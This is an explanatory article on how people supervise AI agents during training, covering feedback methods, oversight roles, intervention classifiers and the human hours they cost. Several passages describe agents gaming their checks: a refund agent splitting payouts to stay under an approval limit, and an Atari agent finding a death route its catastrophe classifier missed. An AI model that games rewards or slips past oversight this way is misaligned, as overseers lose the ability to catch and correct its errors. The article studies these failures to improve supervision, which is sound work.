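# Human Supervision of AI Agents While They Learn: Feedback, Qualified Staff and Cost

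## What does it mean to supervise an AI agent while it is learning?

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions to complete a task, in software or in the physical world. For example, a program that reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order and refunds the money is an agent, but a chatbot that explains the shop's returns policy is not. The boundary is not always clear. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives only common features of agents, mainly that they plan, decide and act with some independence over several steps towards a user's goal.

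People who supervise an agent while it learns both watch it and supply the examples and judgments from which it improves, so their errors can end up in its later behaviour. Most writing on "human oversight" is narrower and deals mainly with systems in use, although much of an agent's learning happens before anyone uses it. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues define oversight as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks, typically at runtime, to reduce risk. Johann Laux, who studies the law of oversight, likewise told an Oxford Internet Institute podcast that it concerns systems in use.

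Suppose an online shoe retailer trains a software agent to handle customers' refund requests. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives refund approval as an example of work that suits an agent, because it requires judgment and involves exceptions that fixed rules handle badly.

### Policy, reward and trial and error

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action, and is usually a neural network. For each situation, the policy assigns a probability to every available action. The refund agent has four actions: pay, refuse, ask the customer for a photograph, or pass the case to a member of staff.

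Reinforcement learning improves a policy by means of a reward, a number that scores how well things went. The agent acts, receives a reward and meets a new situation. Training then adjusts the network so that actions which led to a higher total become more likely. The total usually gives later rewards less weight, through a factor γ a little below 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose the retailer sets the reward at +1 for a correct decision, −1 for a wrong one and −0.1 for each request for a photograph, since customers dislike the delay, and sets γ at 0.9. A customer complains vaguely about a scuffed pair of boots. If an immediate decision is right 70% of the time, its expected reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If a photograph would show which decision is correct, asking for one first yields −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8, so asking is better. But the agent isn't given the 70% figure, and can learn it only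 by making many immediate decisions and getting about 30% of them wrong.

An agent learning by trial and error has to make some errors, because a reward scores the action it took and gives no direct information about the others. The agent therefore has to split its choices between the best action found so far (exploitation) and alternatives (exploration). The simplest scheme picks an action at random with some small probability. If that probability were 5%, an agent handling 2,000 requests a week would make about 100 random choices, and about 25 of those would be payouts made without regard to the merits of the request. Language-model agents explore less crudely, by making varied attempts at the same request, but training works by comparing those attempts, so some still have to turn out worse than others.

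Most mistakes are acceptable when an agent learns by trial and error, but some are too harmful to make even once. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) asks how an agent can learn which actions are catastrophic without trying them. In the extreme case, one of two actions brings unlimited reward and the other unlimited loss, and the agent has no way to tell them apart, so it can only guess. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) concludes that an agent therefore cannot guarantee its own safety in fully general environments and needs guidance from outside.

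Some of that guidance can be a fixed rule. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes "shields", filters that either remove unsafe actions from the agent's options or replace them after the agent has chosen. For example, the retailer could forbid any payout above the price of the order. But somebody has to foresee a danger to write a rule against it, and a person watching the agent will sometimes catch a danger that nobody foresaw.

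### Where the learning happens

Most learning takes place before release, where mistakes do little harm. The retailer can replay last year's requests or have another program play the customers, so no money changes hands when the agent gets a request wrong. Roboticists use physics simulators in the same way. *SafeExplorer* (2026) presents a method for reducing falls while a walking robot trains, but tested it only on a simulated four-legged robot. By the paper's own account, applying the method to hardware remains future work, and a real robot would still need human supervision and emergency stops. Simulated customers have a similar weakness, since they make only the kinds of complaints that somebody thought to include.

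At some point the agent has to act in the real world while a person watches. The refund agent takes real requests while staff stand ready to block it, a self-driving car goes out with a safety driver, and a robot arm practises on real objects. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual arrangement in robotics, in which supervisors correct the robot or take over when it enters a hazardous state or stops making progress. Supervisors therefore do more than prevent harm. *UniIntervene* (2026) points out that automatic safety limits cannot detect an attempt that is safe but makes no progress. Liu et al. also note that constant vigilance tires people, which limits how long and how widely a robot can train.

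Learning can also continue after release. The retailer might retrain its agent every month on customers' complaints, or let it keep notes on past cases and consult them. IMDA gives the example of X0PA's recruitment software, whose users can override the agents' recommendations and give feedback that the company can use to refine the system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of researchers, companies and governments, calls self-improving agents a "moving target" for risk assessment. It cites work by Shanghai AI Lab in which particular incidents in an agent's stored experience made it behave less safely.

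In practice these situations overlap. For example, a retailer might open its agent to a tenth of its customers, have staff approve large payouts and retrain the agent every Friday. The retailer is then testing the agent under watch while the agent is also learning after release.

### The jobs people do

Someone has to set the criteria, and at the retailer the head of customer service does this by writing down how long customers have to return shoes, what counts as damage, and how bad a wrong refusal is compared with a wrong payout. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who use agents, found that they similarly fix instructions, settings and limits before they delegate a task, and calls this "a priori control". The criteria matter more when the agent is learning, because they also shape the reward. If the head of customer service counts only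 wrong payouts as errors, training will favour an agent that refuses too often.

Experienced clerks then demonstrate the work by handling a few hundred requests themselves. The system records what they looked at and what they decided, and training makes the policy more likely to do the same. Once the agent produces decisions of its own, raters judge them. A rater might see two replies to the same angry customer and mark the better one, or score a refusal from one to five. No customer is waiting for a reply during rating. The judgments are used to train the agent, often through a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would score new behaviour.

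When the agent starts dealing with real customers, a supervisor watches it act and can intervene, which means blocking or replacing an action before it takes effect. For example, if the agent is about to pay out $900 for one pair of shoes, the supervisor can block the payment and ask the customer for a receipt instead.

An auditor checks the work of the people supervising the agent. She reviews a sample of last month's ratings and interventions to see whether they were right, but supplies none herself. IMDA suggests two indicators that are easy to collect: how often reviewers override the agent and how long they spend on each case. A low override rate may signal rubber-stamping, and very fast responses may signal fatigue or automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. But when an agent is learning, the override rate may also fall because the agent has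 improved, so the auditor has to read the cases to find out why it fell.

Finally, someone must have the authority to stop the agent. An intervention affects one refund, whereas stopping a learning agent means halting both its actions and its training. The *Singapore Consensus* recommends that operators be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, by means the agent cannot tamper with. The retailer can restore last week's policy in minutes, but getting money back from customers is harder.

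Large organisations spread these jobs over several teams. IMDA reports that PwC Singapore did this for a system that drafts internal reports. One person was accountable for whether the use was appropriate, a risk team advised on controls, the developers handled design and monitoring, and subject specialists had to approve each draft. A shoe retailer may have to give one person several jobs, but it should avoid having the same person rate and audit, since she would be checking her own ratings.

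### How this differs from supervising a finished system

People who supervise a finished system learn which mistakes it tends to make, such as misreading handwritten receipts, and check for those carefully. A learning agent's mistakes change as it learns, so its supervisors have to keep looking for new ones. For example, an agent that handles shoe claims might refuse too many claims for worn soles in March. After raters mark those refusals down, it might by April be paying claims for shoes that customers have worn for two years, and a supervisor who is still looking only for wrongful refusals will miss the new error.

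OpenAI advises keeping a person involved in high-stakes actions, such as large refunds, until confidence in the agent's reliability grows, and the *Singapore Consensus* would similarly relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This otherwise sensible rule is harder to apply to an agent that is still learning, because training has since replaced the policy that produced a good month's results. Those results are still some evidence of how the agent will behave, since a small update may leave most behaviour unchanged, but the retailer would have to test the agent again after each update before relying on them.

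Exploration also leads to errors that no clerk would make. If the reward favours cases closed without staff approval, the agent may learn to split a $600 refund into six payments of $100, each below the approval limit. Supervisors would not be looking for this, and testing before release will not reliably find it because, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues, nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take.

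A supervisor's mistakes can have longer-lasting effects when the agent is still learning. Suppose a supervisor wrongly believes that the retailer refuses returns without the original box, and blocks 40 such refunds. With a finished system, correcting the supervisor ends the problem, but a learning agent can pick up the rule and keep refusing refunds after that supervisor has gone home.

*UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a widely used kind of robot training in which human takeovers become data. One such system, HIL-SERL, stores corrective movements with both the demonstrations and the robot's own recent experience, and learns from both. Clumsy corrections are stored along with good ones. Another method, RLIF, relaxes the assumption that corrections are close to the best possible. It treats the moment of takeover as a penalty and does not require the human's movement to be good. This protects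 against clumsy corrections but not against badly timed ones, because a needless takeover still penalises whatever the robot was doing.

A human supervisor's error can persist even after the supervision ends. *Golden Handcuffs* describes a 2018 method, Human Intervention RL, in which a person blocks catastrophic actions until an AI overseer trained on those interventions takes over. If the person consistently let one kind of catastrophe through, the overseer would have no examples of blocking it.

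### Approving, watching and reviewing afterwards

People can supervise an agent's action in three ways. Those who must approve it before it happens are "in the loop", and those who watch and can step in are "on the loop". Others examine the record later. IMDA sets out a finer scale with four levels: a human approves every action, approves at significant steps, approves only at critical steps, or merely observes and may audit afterwards.

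Of the three arrangements, only approval prevents the agent from acting until a person agrees. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a review in which the system pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. This is the strongest protection available for a payment or a file deletion, provided that the reviewer sees the right information. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in its details. For example, a supervisor who approves "refund the customer for the damaged pair" has not checked the account number. The paper adds that a person shown every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

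Approving actions one at a time can also miss patterns. Langer and colleagues report that a working group on recruitment software separated individual risks from aggregate ones such as long-term discrimination. Each of the retailer's refusals may look defensible even if customers with poor English are refused far more often, and someone reviewing single cases is unlikely to notice. The *Singapore Consensus* considers it impossible for people to approve each action once agents carry out long chains of them, and according to *Agent-Native Applications*, overly frequent requests can lower the quality of review. The usual compromise is to require approval only for actions that are costly, irreversible or unusual for the agent. According to IMDA, Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy reads files freely but by default needs permission to edit them or run commands.

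Watching an agent scales better than approving each action, and users move towards it as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, which at that time asked for approval of every action by default. Newer users switched approvals off in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Yet interruptions also rose, from 5% of the agent's turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent, not a reduction in oversight. That is plausible, though the number of interruptions does not show how many errors users missed. Watching is also less risky in coding because mistakes can usually be undone. Across Anthropic's wider sample of nearly a million agent actions, about half of them in software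 engineering, only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

A supervisor who reacts two seconds after an agent issues a refund is too late to prevent it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may fail for agents that act at superhuman speed or take steps that nobody can undo. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that a human who receives the wrong evidence, or arrives after the change has happened, exercises no meaningful control. Watching works where harm builds up slowly enough for a person to notice it in time, as when a robot arm drifts towards the edge of a table or an agent begins to refuse every request from one region.

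Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards cannot prevent a mistake, but it can help keep the agent from learning to repeat it. A wrong refund loses the retailer money, and it does further damage if training treats it as a good example. The retailer can avoid this second harm by holding each week's cases back from training until someone has reviewed them. Reviewers can also compare hundreds of cases side by side and find patterns missed during approval. They need to check how the agent reached its decisions as well as the decisions themselves. An agent that correctly refuses a claim for a bad reason will pass a check of outcomes, and training may then strengthen the bad reasoning along with the refusal.

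## How does human feedback reach the agent and change it?

Feedback changes an agent when a training step uses it to adjust the numbers inside the agent's network. That step needs either an action to copy, which demonstrations and corrections provide, or a score to raise, which ratings, comparisons and written criteria provide. Only people who can do a task can show the agent how, but others can still judge the result. For example, plenty of people can recognise a well-folded shirt without being able to steer a robot through folding one.

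### Demonstrations that the agent imitates

A demonstrator does the task through the same controls the agent uses. The retailer's clerks do this when they handle refund requests themselves. With a robot, an operator usually steers the arms by remote control while the system records the camera images and the movements.

For each recorded situation s and action a, training reduces the loss −ln π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability the policy gives to that action. If a clerk asked for a photograph and the policy gave that action a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. When training raises the probability to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.22. The loss is the same whether or not the clerk was right.

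Producing demonstrations also takes longer than the recordings themselves. *Zetta-RSR* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 300 robot demonstrations took 32 hours of human work but contained only 12 hours of robot motion. People presumably spent much of the remaining time preparing scenes and repeating failed attempts.

More demonstrations don't always produce a better agent. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a robot trained by imitation to flip an object in a pan succeeded 47% of the time after 20 demonstrations and 46% after 200.

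### Scores given during or after an attempt

A person can instead watch the agent and score its actions, for example by pressing one key for good and another for bad. The system records each score with the action it followed, and training treats the score as a reward. The person has to be present but doesn't need to be able to do the task. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe two earlier systems that learned only during sessions when a trainer gave feedback. They point out that this won't work for a task that takes thousands of hours of practice. Another early system, TAMER, fitted a reward function to the trainer's scores, but only for much simpler tasks.

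Robot developers often ask for a single score at the end of each attempt. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained robots at the company Physical Intelligence to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. Raters judged each attempt on several qualities, and the system combined their answers into one label, success or failure. The reward was −1 for every step before the end, 0 for finishing successfully and a large penalty for failing. Succeeding in 300 steps therefore totals about −300 and in 400 steps about −400, so training favours speed as well as success.

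One label for several minutes of movement gives little guidance about any particular movement, so the system trains a second network, called a value function, to predict from the camera images how many steps remain before success. If that number falls more than expected after a movement, the movement probably helped. The system marks each movement as helpful or not, trains the policy on both kinds with the mark as an extra input, and then runs the robot with the mark set to "helpful".

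This can remove a specific fault without anyone demonstrating the right behaviour again. In one test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, which people scored but did not correct, it succeeded 97% of the time. However, this took 1,200 attempts in total, and somebody had to put the shirt back each time.

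### Comparisons of two behaviours

People also find it hard to use a numerical scale consistently. A rater who gives a reply four out of five on Monday may give a similar one three on Thursday. Christiano and colleagues found that people were much more consistent when choosing the better of two behaviours, and the modern form of the comparison method comes from their paper.

Their raters saw two video clips side by side, each one to two seconds long. They chose the better clip, called the two equal, or said that they could not compare them. The system stored the clips with the choice and discarded the pairs that raters could not compare. It then fitted a reward model, a network that gives every step of behaviour a number. The reward of clip A, written rA, is the sum of the numbers for its steps, and likewise for B. The model turns the two rewards into a prediction of what the rater will choose:

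P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If the rewards are equal, the predicted chance is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1.0, the chance is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. If it is higher by 3.0, the chance is 95%. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' points predicts how often one will beat the other.

The reward model starts with arbitrary numbers, and training corrects them by comparing its predictions with the raters' choices. The loss for each comparison is −ln of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. Suppose the model scores A 1.0 higher than B, which means it gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. The loss is then −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the rater prefers A and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if she prefers B.

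Training then changes the network slightly to reduce the loss. This widens the gap if the rater chose A and narrows it if she chose B. The strength of the push equals the probability the model gave to the choice she did not make, so it is 0.27 if she agreed with the prediction and 0.73 if she did not. A judgment that contradicts the prediction therefore moves the model about 2.7 times as strongly as one that matches it.

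Suppose that 100 raters compare the same two clips and 73 of them prefer A. At a gap of 1.0, the 73 small pushes one way balance the 27 larger pushes the other way, and the gap stops changing. The gap therefore measures how much people agree about which clip is better, so a slight improvement that everybody notices will produce a larger gap than a big one that people disagree about.

Christiano and colleagues rescaled the rewards to average zero, since only differences between rewards affect the prediction and adding 10 to every reward would change nothing. They also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. This keeps the predicted chance of any choice above 5% and the loss below 3.0, which limits the damage from an accidental answer.

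"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested its method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, with the real score hidden from the agent. Most raters were contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task. A typical comparison took them three to five seconds, and the experiments required between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. On the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the real score.

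Training on the games took 5,500 comparisons, with mixed results. Human feedback worked better than ordinary training on the driving game Enduro, apparently because raters rewarded any progress towards passing another car. On Qbert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The robotics results with human raters come from a single run per task, so small differences there mean little.

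The researchers themselves trained a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, a task for which no scoring formula existed, with 900 comparisons in under an hour. The movement would have been hard to demonstrate by hand, but it was easy to see which of two attempts looked more like a backflip.

### How the fitted reward model trains the policy

The reward model now scores each step the agent takes, in place of the rater, and ordinary reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the refund agent drafts three replies to one complaint, and the reward model scores them 1.2, 0.4 and −0.1. The average is 0.5, so a typical training step would make the first reply more likely and the other two less likely, especially the third. The agent can repeat this millions of times without a person present. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, raters judged less than 1%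 of what the agent did.

A reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what people have judged, and as the policy improves, it starts doing things that no rater has seen. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless identical rallies. Their main method therefore sent raters new clips throughout training and refitted the reward model while the agent kept acting. It gave priority to pairs of clips on which several copies of the reward model disagreed, but on some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random.

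A second precaution is to penalise the policy for moving far from where it started. As Amin and colleagues set out in their summary of the standard method, training then maximises

expected reward − β × D

where D measures how far the policy's choices have moved from those of a reference policy, and β sets the price of moving. If β is too low, the agent can exploit errors in the reward model, and if it is too high, the feedback barely changes the agent.

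The method later spread to language models, for which raters compare whole replies instead of video clips. OpenAI trained the first version of ChatGPT, released in 2022, partly this way. A later variant, direct preference optimisation, fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but the rater's job is the same. Comparing two replies about a disputed refund takes far longer than the three to five seconds needed to compare video clips, because the rater has to read both replies and check them against the order.

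### Corrections made by taking over

Comparisons show an agent which of its attempts was better, but a robot that keeps missing a socket may never produce a good attempt to compare. Demonstrations provide good attempts but rarely show how to recover from mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains how the agent's errors then compound. A skilled driver stays in the middle of the road, so her demonstrations contain almost no examples of steering back from the edge. An agent that copies her well but imperfectly drifts a little to one side and reaches a situation missing from its data, where it makes more mistakes and drifts further.

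The number of mistakes an agent makes can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of the steps in situations that the expert visits, and the task lasts 50 steps. If each error affected only one step, the expected total would be 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 mistakes. But if an error leaves the agent making mistakes for the rest of the task, each of the 50 chances to err can lead to as many as 50 mistakes, and the expected total can reach 50² × 0.01 = 25. This is a worst case, and an agent that easily gets back on course will do much better.

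Ross and colleagues' remedy, called DAgger, lets the agent act and asks the expert what she would have done in the situations it reaches. The agent is then retrained on her answers together with the earlier demonstrations, and the process repeats. *DreamVLA* (2026) tested this on a simulated humanoid robot, with what appears to be a trained controller as the expert. On a picking task, 800 recordings of the expert alone gave a success rate of 0%. When 600 of the 800 came from rounds that included the learner's own situations, success rose to 54%. On opening a drawer, the same change raised success only from 54% to 60%, so drift is a much bigger problem for some tasks than for others.

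People find it awkward to say how they would steer while somebody else is steering, so most robot developers rely on takeovers, in which a person takes control of the robot. In *DeMaVLA* (2026), an operator guides a clothes-folding robot back to a state from which it can continue, and the system records the camera images and how she moved the robot. The robot then learns to imitate these recordings along with the demonstrations.

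A few corrections can have a large effect on a robot that already has general skills. *FlowDAgger* (Murray, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts with a large pretrained policy that generates movements from random noise. For each correction, the system finds the noise that would have led the policy to make the operator's movement, and trains a small extra network to supply that noise. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combines corrections with reinforcement learning, and *Pixel-UMI* (2026) uses repeated rounds of correction.

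| System and task | Corrections | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues: packing a toolbox | 10 episodes | 13% | 80% |
| Murray and colleagues: stacking glassware | 5 episodes | 26% | 76% |
| Murray and colleagues: inserting a plug | 20 episodes | 60% | 72% |
| Zhao and colleagues: hanging a snack packet | about 20 episodes, then 70 under supervision | 0% | 85% |
| *Pixel-UMI*: folding a box and hanging a jacket | two rounds | 7% | 80% |

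The last row gives average progress through the task, and the others give the share of attempts that succeeded. Murray and colleagues' robots improved on all eight real tasks, from an average of 48% to 77%. Fine-tuning the policy on extra demonstrations reached 65%, so corrections helped more, though not by as much as the toolbox result alone would suggest. Each of those success rates is based on 30 attempts, so differences of a few points could easily be chance.

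The method also helps the robot keep its existing skills. After learning to use a hammer in simulation, the adapted policy still succeeded on 88% of attempts at five other tasks, down from 96%, whereas fine-tuning on hammer demonstrations cut that figure to 2%. However, corrections can only bring out movements that the original policy can produce.

The effect of a correction depends on how training uses it. HIL-SERL, the method from Luo and colleagues mentioned earlier, uses corrections both as good examples and as experience for reinforcement learning. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, it inserted a memory card into a computer 48% of the time and never assembled a car dashboard. With corrections and 20 to 30 demonstrations, it succeeded in all 100 trials of each task after at most two hours of training. Imitating a similar number of corrections without reinforcement learning succeeded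 29% of the time on the memory card and 41% on the dashboard.

Zhao and colleagues found that operators' corrections to a robot arm varied about three times as much for some joints as for others. A robot that copies every detail learns that variation too. Their system estimates how consistent the corrections are for each joint, follows them closely where they are consistent, and has the robot learn the rest by trial and error. Another method, which simply replaced the robot's proposed actions with human corrections, lowered success at plugging in a phone charger from 90% to 58% on the same amount of data, although success recovered with about three times as much data.

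How the operator intervenes also affects learning. Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task. The robot is then rewarded after movements that would have failed without help, so training overrates those movements. The team found that the robot learned faster when the operator made short, specific corrections and let it explore in between. This takes some restraint and enough skill with the controls to recover from a bad position.

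Even a well-timed takeover usually shows a robot how to get out of trouble, not how to avoid it. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) addresses this by letting the operator rewind the robot. When the robot is about to fail, the operator pauses it and picks an earlier moment, and the robot retraces its movements to that point. The operator then demonstrates a better way to continue. The system stores this correction with the attempt it replaced, and trains the policy to favour the correction and avoid the original. For plugging in a network cable, the developers collected 200 demonstrations and 450 of these correction episodes. Rewinding is less suitable for tasks such as handling an egg, which may break, because the robot can retrace its own movements but cannot always restore what it has changed.

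Amin and colleagues note that taking over to correct a robot disrupts its work, that even experts correct inconsistently, and that corrections do little for qualities such as overall speed. They therefore combined several kinds of feedback. Takeovers dealt with the large mistakes, and scored practice refined the rest of the robot's behavior. For box assembly, each of two rounds included 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections, all scored for success. After the second round, the robot completed about twice as many boxes an hour as before.

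### Checkable rewards and written criteria

For some tasks nobody needs to judge each attempt, because a program can check the result. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) notes that this works especially well in mathematics and programming, where an answer key or software tests can replace the reward model. The retailer could do the same by building a practice version of its order system, with a made-up customer, order and complaint. After the agent had dealt with the complaint, a program would check whether the right amount had gone to the right account.

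The human work then consists of inventing a realistic complaint, deciding the correct outcome and writing a test that accepts every good solution and no bad ones. Such a test is hard to write. If it checks only the amount refunded, an agent can pass after refunding the wrong customer. If it requires a particular sequence of steps, it fails an agent that found a better one. An error in a test affects every attempt at that task, not just one judgment as a rater's error does.

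Robot developers also need programs to recognise success from camera images. Luo and colleagues typically spent about five minutes collecting 200 images of finished tasks and 1,000 of unfinished ones, then trained a classifier on them. They added more examples where the classifier made mistakes. Zhao and colleagues counted an attempt to lay a cloth on a frame as a success when the overlap between the cloth and the target area passed 85%.

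No simple program can check whether a reply to an angry customer is fair and clear. For work like this, *Rubrics as Rewards* bases the reward on a rubric, a list of criteria for what a good answer should or should not do. A person who knows the work writes the rubric and gives each criterion a weight. An AI grader, a model that scores work in place of a human rater, then decides whether the answer meets each criterion.

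*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula. An answer earns the weight of every desirable property it has and of every undesirable property it avoids, and the total is divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose the head of customer service writes these criteria for the scuffed boots:

- checks the date of purchase (weight 5)
- explains the decision (weight 3)
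- promises a refund before checking the order (weight −4)

A reply that checks the date, gives no explanation and makes no premature promise gets a reward of (5 + 0 + 4) / 12 = 0.75. If it did make the promise, it would get 5 / 12 = 0.42. Training then uses these rewards in the same way as those from a reward model.

Written criteria can also help where a program can check the answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of these methods, describes work that combined checkable rewards for questions with a definite answer and written criteria for open-ended ones, which worked better than either alone. Other researchers used criteria to penalise faulty steps in mathematical solutions that reached the right answer. The retailer has the same problem when its agent correctly refuses a request for a bad reason, and a criterion about the reasoning allows training to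 address it. The survey also covers a system in which experts wrote the criteria for complicated instructions, and the resulting models improved on agent tasks they had not trained on.

These methods change how much feedback an hour of human work can produce. Suppose the retailer writes six criteria for each of 500 complaints, and the agent attempts every complaint 80 times during training. The grader then makes 240,000 judgments from 3,000 written criteria. With comparisons, people would have to keep rating new pairs as the agent changed. The papers describe training methods, not workforces, so they don't show how many people have moved from rating answers to designing tasks and criteria in 2025 and 2026. But the methods imply a shift toward design work, which requires a different skill. A rater can prefer one reply without being able to say why, but someone writing a rubric has to explain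 the reason in words that a grader can apply to replies nobody has seen yet.

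## How much human time does it take to watch an agent learn?

Raters need to see only a small part of what an agent does, because a reward model predicts how they would judge the rest. A supervisor who has to prevent a disaster must see every action, because the disaster could come in any part she skipped. She has to keep doing this until something else can take over.

### Blocking catastrophes in three Atari games

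Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) measured how long people had to watch agents learning to play Atari games in *Trial without Error*, which introduced Human Intervention RL, the method mentioned earlier. Two of the researchers watched the agents, with the game slowed down so that they could keep up. When an agent was about to do something catastrophic, they blocked the action, and the system sent the game a safe one instead and penalized the agent.

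After about 4.5 hours, the researchers stopped watching the agent and trained a classifier on their recorded decisions to predict which actions a person would have blocked. The classifier then screened the agent's actions for another 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed. Because letting a catastrophe through is worse than blocking a harmless action, the researchers set it to block anything slightly suspicious, as long as the agent could still learn the game.

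Losing at Atari does no real harm, so the researchers had to choose something in each game to count as a catastrophe. In Pong, the agent caused one by moving its paddle close to the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders by shooting its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner by losing a life on the first level. The researchers chose outcomes that a person could prevent at the last moment without being good at the game. Losing a point in Pong would not have qualified, because the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames earlier.

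Unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, while supervised agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, supervision reduced deaths from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000. But these agents play for millions of frames, and even at the lower rate they would die about 1,000 times in 10 million frames.

An earlier classifier for Road Runner did much worse, and this took a long time to discover. An agent can score more points in this game by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level instead of struggling with the second. The classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare early in training. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The classifier's training data presumably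 contained nothing like this, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent.

The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 frames they had labelled and retrained the classifier. Deaths fell twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. This is only one case, but those 20 minutes probably helped more than another few hours of watching would have.

Saunders and colleagues also tried a method that would take less human time. They penalised catastrophes heavily and stopped blocking them once the agents seemed to have learned, but the agents never stopped causing them. In Pong, even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and 30%. Further training was overwriting what it had learned, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, which is one more reason not to rely on a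 learning agent's past record. When the researchers switched learning off and made the agent always take its most likely action, it stopped attempting catastrophes.

A classifier can monitor an agent indefinitely, and people can sometimes reuse it for other agents. The Pong classifier worked unchanged on several others, including one the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden area. For a danger this simple, people may need to watch only once.

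### Why a safer agent costs more to supervise

The human time needed to train such a classifier is the time per label multiplied by the number of labels. The labels have to include enough catastrophes for the classifier to learn what one looks like. If the agent attempts a catastrophe once in every ρ observations, and the classifier needs N examples, somebody has to look at about ρ × N observations. Saunders and colleagues therefore write the total time as

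C = t × ρ × N

where t is the number of seconds a person spends on each observation. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in every 166 observations, and the classifier needed 120 examples:

0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

The total was this low because the agent was a beginner and kept heading for the forbidden area. After 200,000 frames it had learned to stay away, and attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If the researchers had started with an agent that was already this careful, the same 120 examples would have taken

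0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 seconds, or about 110 days without a break

For someone working 40 hours a week, that is about 67 weeks.

A careful agent takes more human time to supervise because the classifier needs failures to learn from, and the supervisor must check more decisions to find each one. Suppose one in 50 of the refund agent's early decisions is a seriously harmful payout, and a clerk needs 30 seconds to check each decision. Collecting 120 examples of harmful payouts takes 6,000 requests and 50 hours of checking. At 2,000 requests a week, the retailer can do this in three weeks. If the agent improves until only one decision in 5,000 is harmful, collecting 120 examples takes 600,000 requests and 5,000 hours, and the requests would take nearly six years to arrive.

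Dangers that an agent meets only late in training cause the same problem. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent of that period might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a person would need at least a year to watch all those frames. It would take about two and a half years without a break at Pong's rate of 0.8 seconds per frame. They concluded that their method would not scale even to other Atari games. More recent agents often learn from far less experience, so a person has less to watch, but they also learn to avoid a danger sooner and so produce fewer examples of it.

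In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) used the same formula. Labelling took about three hours for a task with a sliding puck and one with a jointed arm, and about five hours for a simulated four-legged walker. Each label took about 0.1 seconds because the person only had to judge whether the agent was touching an obstacle. At that speed, a person can give 108,000 labels in three hours, over five times as many as in Pong.

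They also kept the agent failing. They sometimes started it right next to the obstacle, and they hid the penalty for hitting it so that the agent would not quickly learn to stay away. This was harmless because all the tasks were simulated. With a real robot, the supervisor could react too late each time it started that close to the obstacle.

The follow-up also dealt with dangers that a person can't avert at the last moment. A puck with weak brakes has to slow down long before it reaches the obstacle, so the system predicted the agent's next several steps and intervened if they led to a collision. This almost eliminated catastrophes in the puck tasks and reduced them in the others. A version of the 2017 method that judged only the current action worked well in just one of the five tasks, the one where the puck could stop at once.

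### Counting hours with real robots

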